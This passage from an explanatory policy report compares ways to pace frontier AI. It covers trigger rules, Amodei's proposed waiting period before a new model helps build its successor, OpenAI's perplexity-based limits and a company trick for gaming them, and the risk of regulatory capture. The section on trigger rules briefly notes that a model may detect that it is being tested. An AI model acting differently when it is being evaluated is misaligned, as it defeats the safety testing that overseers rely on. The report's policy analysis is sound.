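| Staged approval | Several years | High, because useful products wait | Hard once companies and officials depend on it |
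| Trigger rule | Years to prepare, then days or months | Low until it takes effect | Depends on the duty |
| Expiry date | None of its own | Low, apart from the work of renewal | Automatic |
| Pause | Days for one company, years for an international agreement | Very high | Easy to lift, though companies may catch up quickly |

Reporting duties are the easiest to expand because California and New York already have some. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

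Auditors take longer because they need training. Khan examines a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before a model's release. The evaluators could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the agency's staff and equipment. The framework also relies on a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. Since there are only about five leading developers, Khan suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent.

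Amodei argued in June that AI needs the kind of rigorous testing that cars, aircraft and drugs go through, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If governments approved AI models in stages, as they do drugs, the first stage would have to take place in a sealed computer system, before the developer's staff started using the model. But drug trials take years, and a developer may replace a model within months.

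Expiry dates are easy to add and make the other tools easier to justify. Suppose automatic expiry reduces the extra cost of a bad rule in the timing model from 3 to 1. The threshold then falls to 0.03, and starting the three-year safeguard immediately becomes worthwhile at all three arrival rates. But legislators don't always use expiry dates well. The US Congress let its assault weapons ban lapse in 2004, yet it repeatedly renewed surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act that it had meant to be temporary. An AI law could also lapse just as the danger arrives.

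Even people who want AI to slow down disagree about whether to pause it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing.

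Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That would shrink the problem, but Chinese companies could still make progress on their own.

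In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause from "pacing", in which governments or companies choose how fast AI develops. He expects politicians to try pacing eventually, perhaps after more accidents, and to use a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### What should set off a trigger rule?

Legislators can prepare without agreeing on a date by writing a trigger rule, a duty that takes effect when a measurable condition is met. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues similarly asked governments to plan which findings about AI should lead to which policies.

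The trigger has to come early enough for the safeguard to be ready before models become dangerous. At the pace Greenblatt measured in 2025, the length of software task that AI models can complete doubles about every 135 days. Suppose models become dangerous at some task length, and the safeguard takes 270 days to set up. Task length will double twice in that time, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous length. If the safeguard takes two years, the trigger has to be set at about a fortieth of the dangerous length, and companies would reasonably object that models at that level are harmless. A trigger rule therefore works best when the statute, the staff and the test methods are already in place, and only a quick final step remains.

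Legislators also have to choose what to measure. Computing power is easy to check, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the hazard more directly, although a model may detect that it is being tested. The share of research that AI does would be a natural trigger for rules on automated AI research, but much of the evidence comes from companies' internal data and their staff's estimates. Accidents are the hardest to dispute, but a rule that waits for one comes too late to prevent the first disaster.

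### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and power for the government to block dangerous models. The speed limit is the newest idea. AI companies already use their models to write code and filter data, but at the extreme a model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei considers that extreme dangerous and looked for a workable line between it and current practice.

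He proposes requiring a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. In the meantime, the company could keep using its older models for research.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei described the wait as an experiment that might grow. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require, which suggests that a company thinks it can do little alone.

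Even the full wait would delay AI progress fairly little. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

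Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. But a much simpler calculation also gives a modest delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, whereas Amodei had hoped in his first essay that pacing might add an extra year or two.

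The wait can also give outsiders time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. An agency that wants the wait to be useful should work out how long its tests take and set the period accordingly.

The wording would also need work, because a company could release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and never trigger the wait. Safety research, which Anthropic's wait allows, may also be hard to separate from capabilities research. For example, a tool that helps engineers find errors in training code could serve both purposes.

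### Limits based on perplexity

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give "human empowerment" as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

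They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model was, on average, about the piece of text that came next. Suppose a model gave the next three pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying them gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki published figures for loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

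Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a trigger because it falls when researchers find more efficient methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it a better guide for this reason, and himself calls it a good candidate for one such measure. It is also continuous, and companies can calculate it before the later stages of training.

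Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss record in reply, but he objected to using loss as a limit. Each company measures its models on its own code, so the scores can't be compared. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's best example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of the difference arose after pretraining. Kaplan fears that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

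Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how much progress would escape the limit. Among reasoning models with public weights and the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Those models may differ, however, and a limit would give the companies more reason to improve the later stages.

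Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain how a company could cheat a perplexity limit. It could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite and make it appear far from the limit. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

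They also worry about "overhang", meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place, and a company could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted or broken. Someone might also steal the methods. Other ways to slow AI, including a waiting period, have a similar problem.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party runs it. They think an outsider could fairly easily build a shared test text, which would answer Kaplan's point about comparison, and that companies could add limits on later training. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, but it is a fair criticism of the published version, which can't stop anyone because it doesn't put a number on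 its limit.

### Who gains from these rules?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of competitors or the public. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that kept every company in its current position would help the leader most, whether or not its chief executive was sincere.

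Some parts of the November plan don't fit this charge well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and that compliance should not protect companies from being sued. A company trying to shield itself would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic's earlier draft bill, by contrast, would have overridden some state laws. The plan's obligations would also fall on leading developers, so they would do little to keep small companies out of ordinary AI products.

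Regulatory capture can also develop after a law passes. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, which would let them see far more than an occasional visitor could. Bank supervisors have had similar access, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. A government could reduce this risk by paying the evaluators itself, moving them between companies and limiting how soon they could work for a company they had inspected.

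### Keeping a bad definition out of the law

A commentary in Lawfare warns that the definitions in state and federal bills may not fit future models. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, similarly criticize legislators who leave a law unchanged for five to ten years after writing it. Their example is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. More efficient methods could produce dangerous models below it, and developers might train several models just under the limit to avoid the rules.

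Article 51 of the EU's law lets the European Commission change the threshold as technology develops, although they say the law has no provision for this. This is a better model for other laws than a number that only legislators can change. A perplexity threshold would need the same flexibility, because perplexity would no longer mean much if a company stopped training its models to predict the next piece of text.

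A statute could describe the danger and the duty in general terms, as nanomaterial laws might have done, and let an agency choose and update the measures used to determine which models are covered. The agency could combine several measures, so that a model below the threshold on one would still be covered by another. This discretion gives officials more power and lobbyists more opportunities to influence them. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting the agency tighten a threshold immediately but requiring public notice and published evidence before it loosens one.
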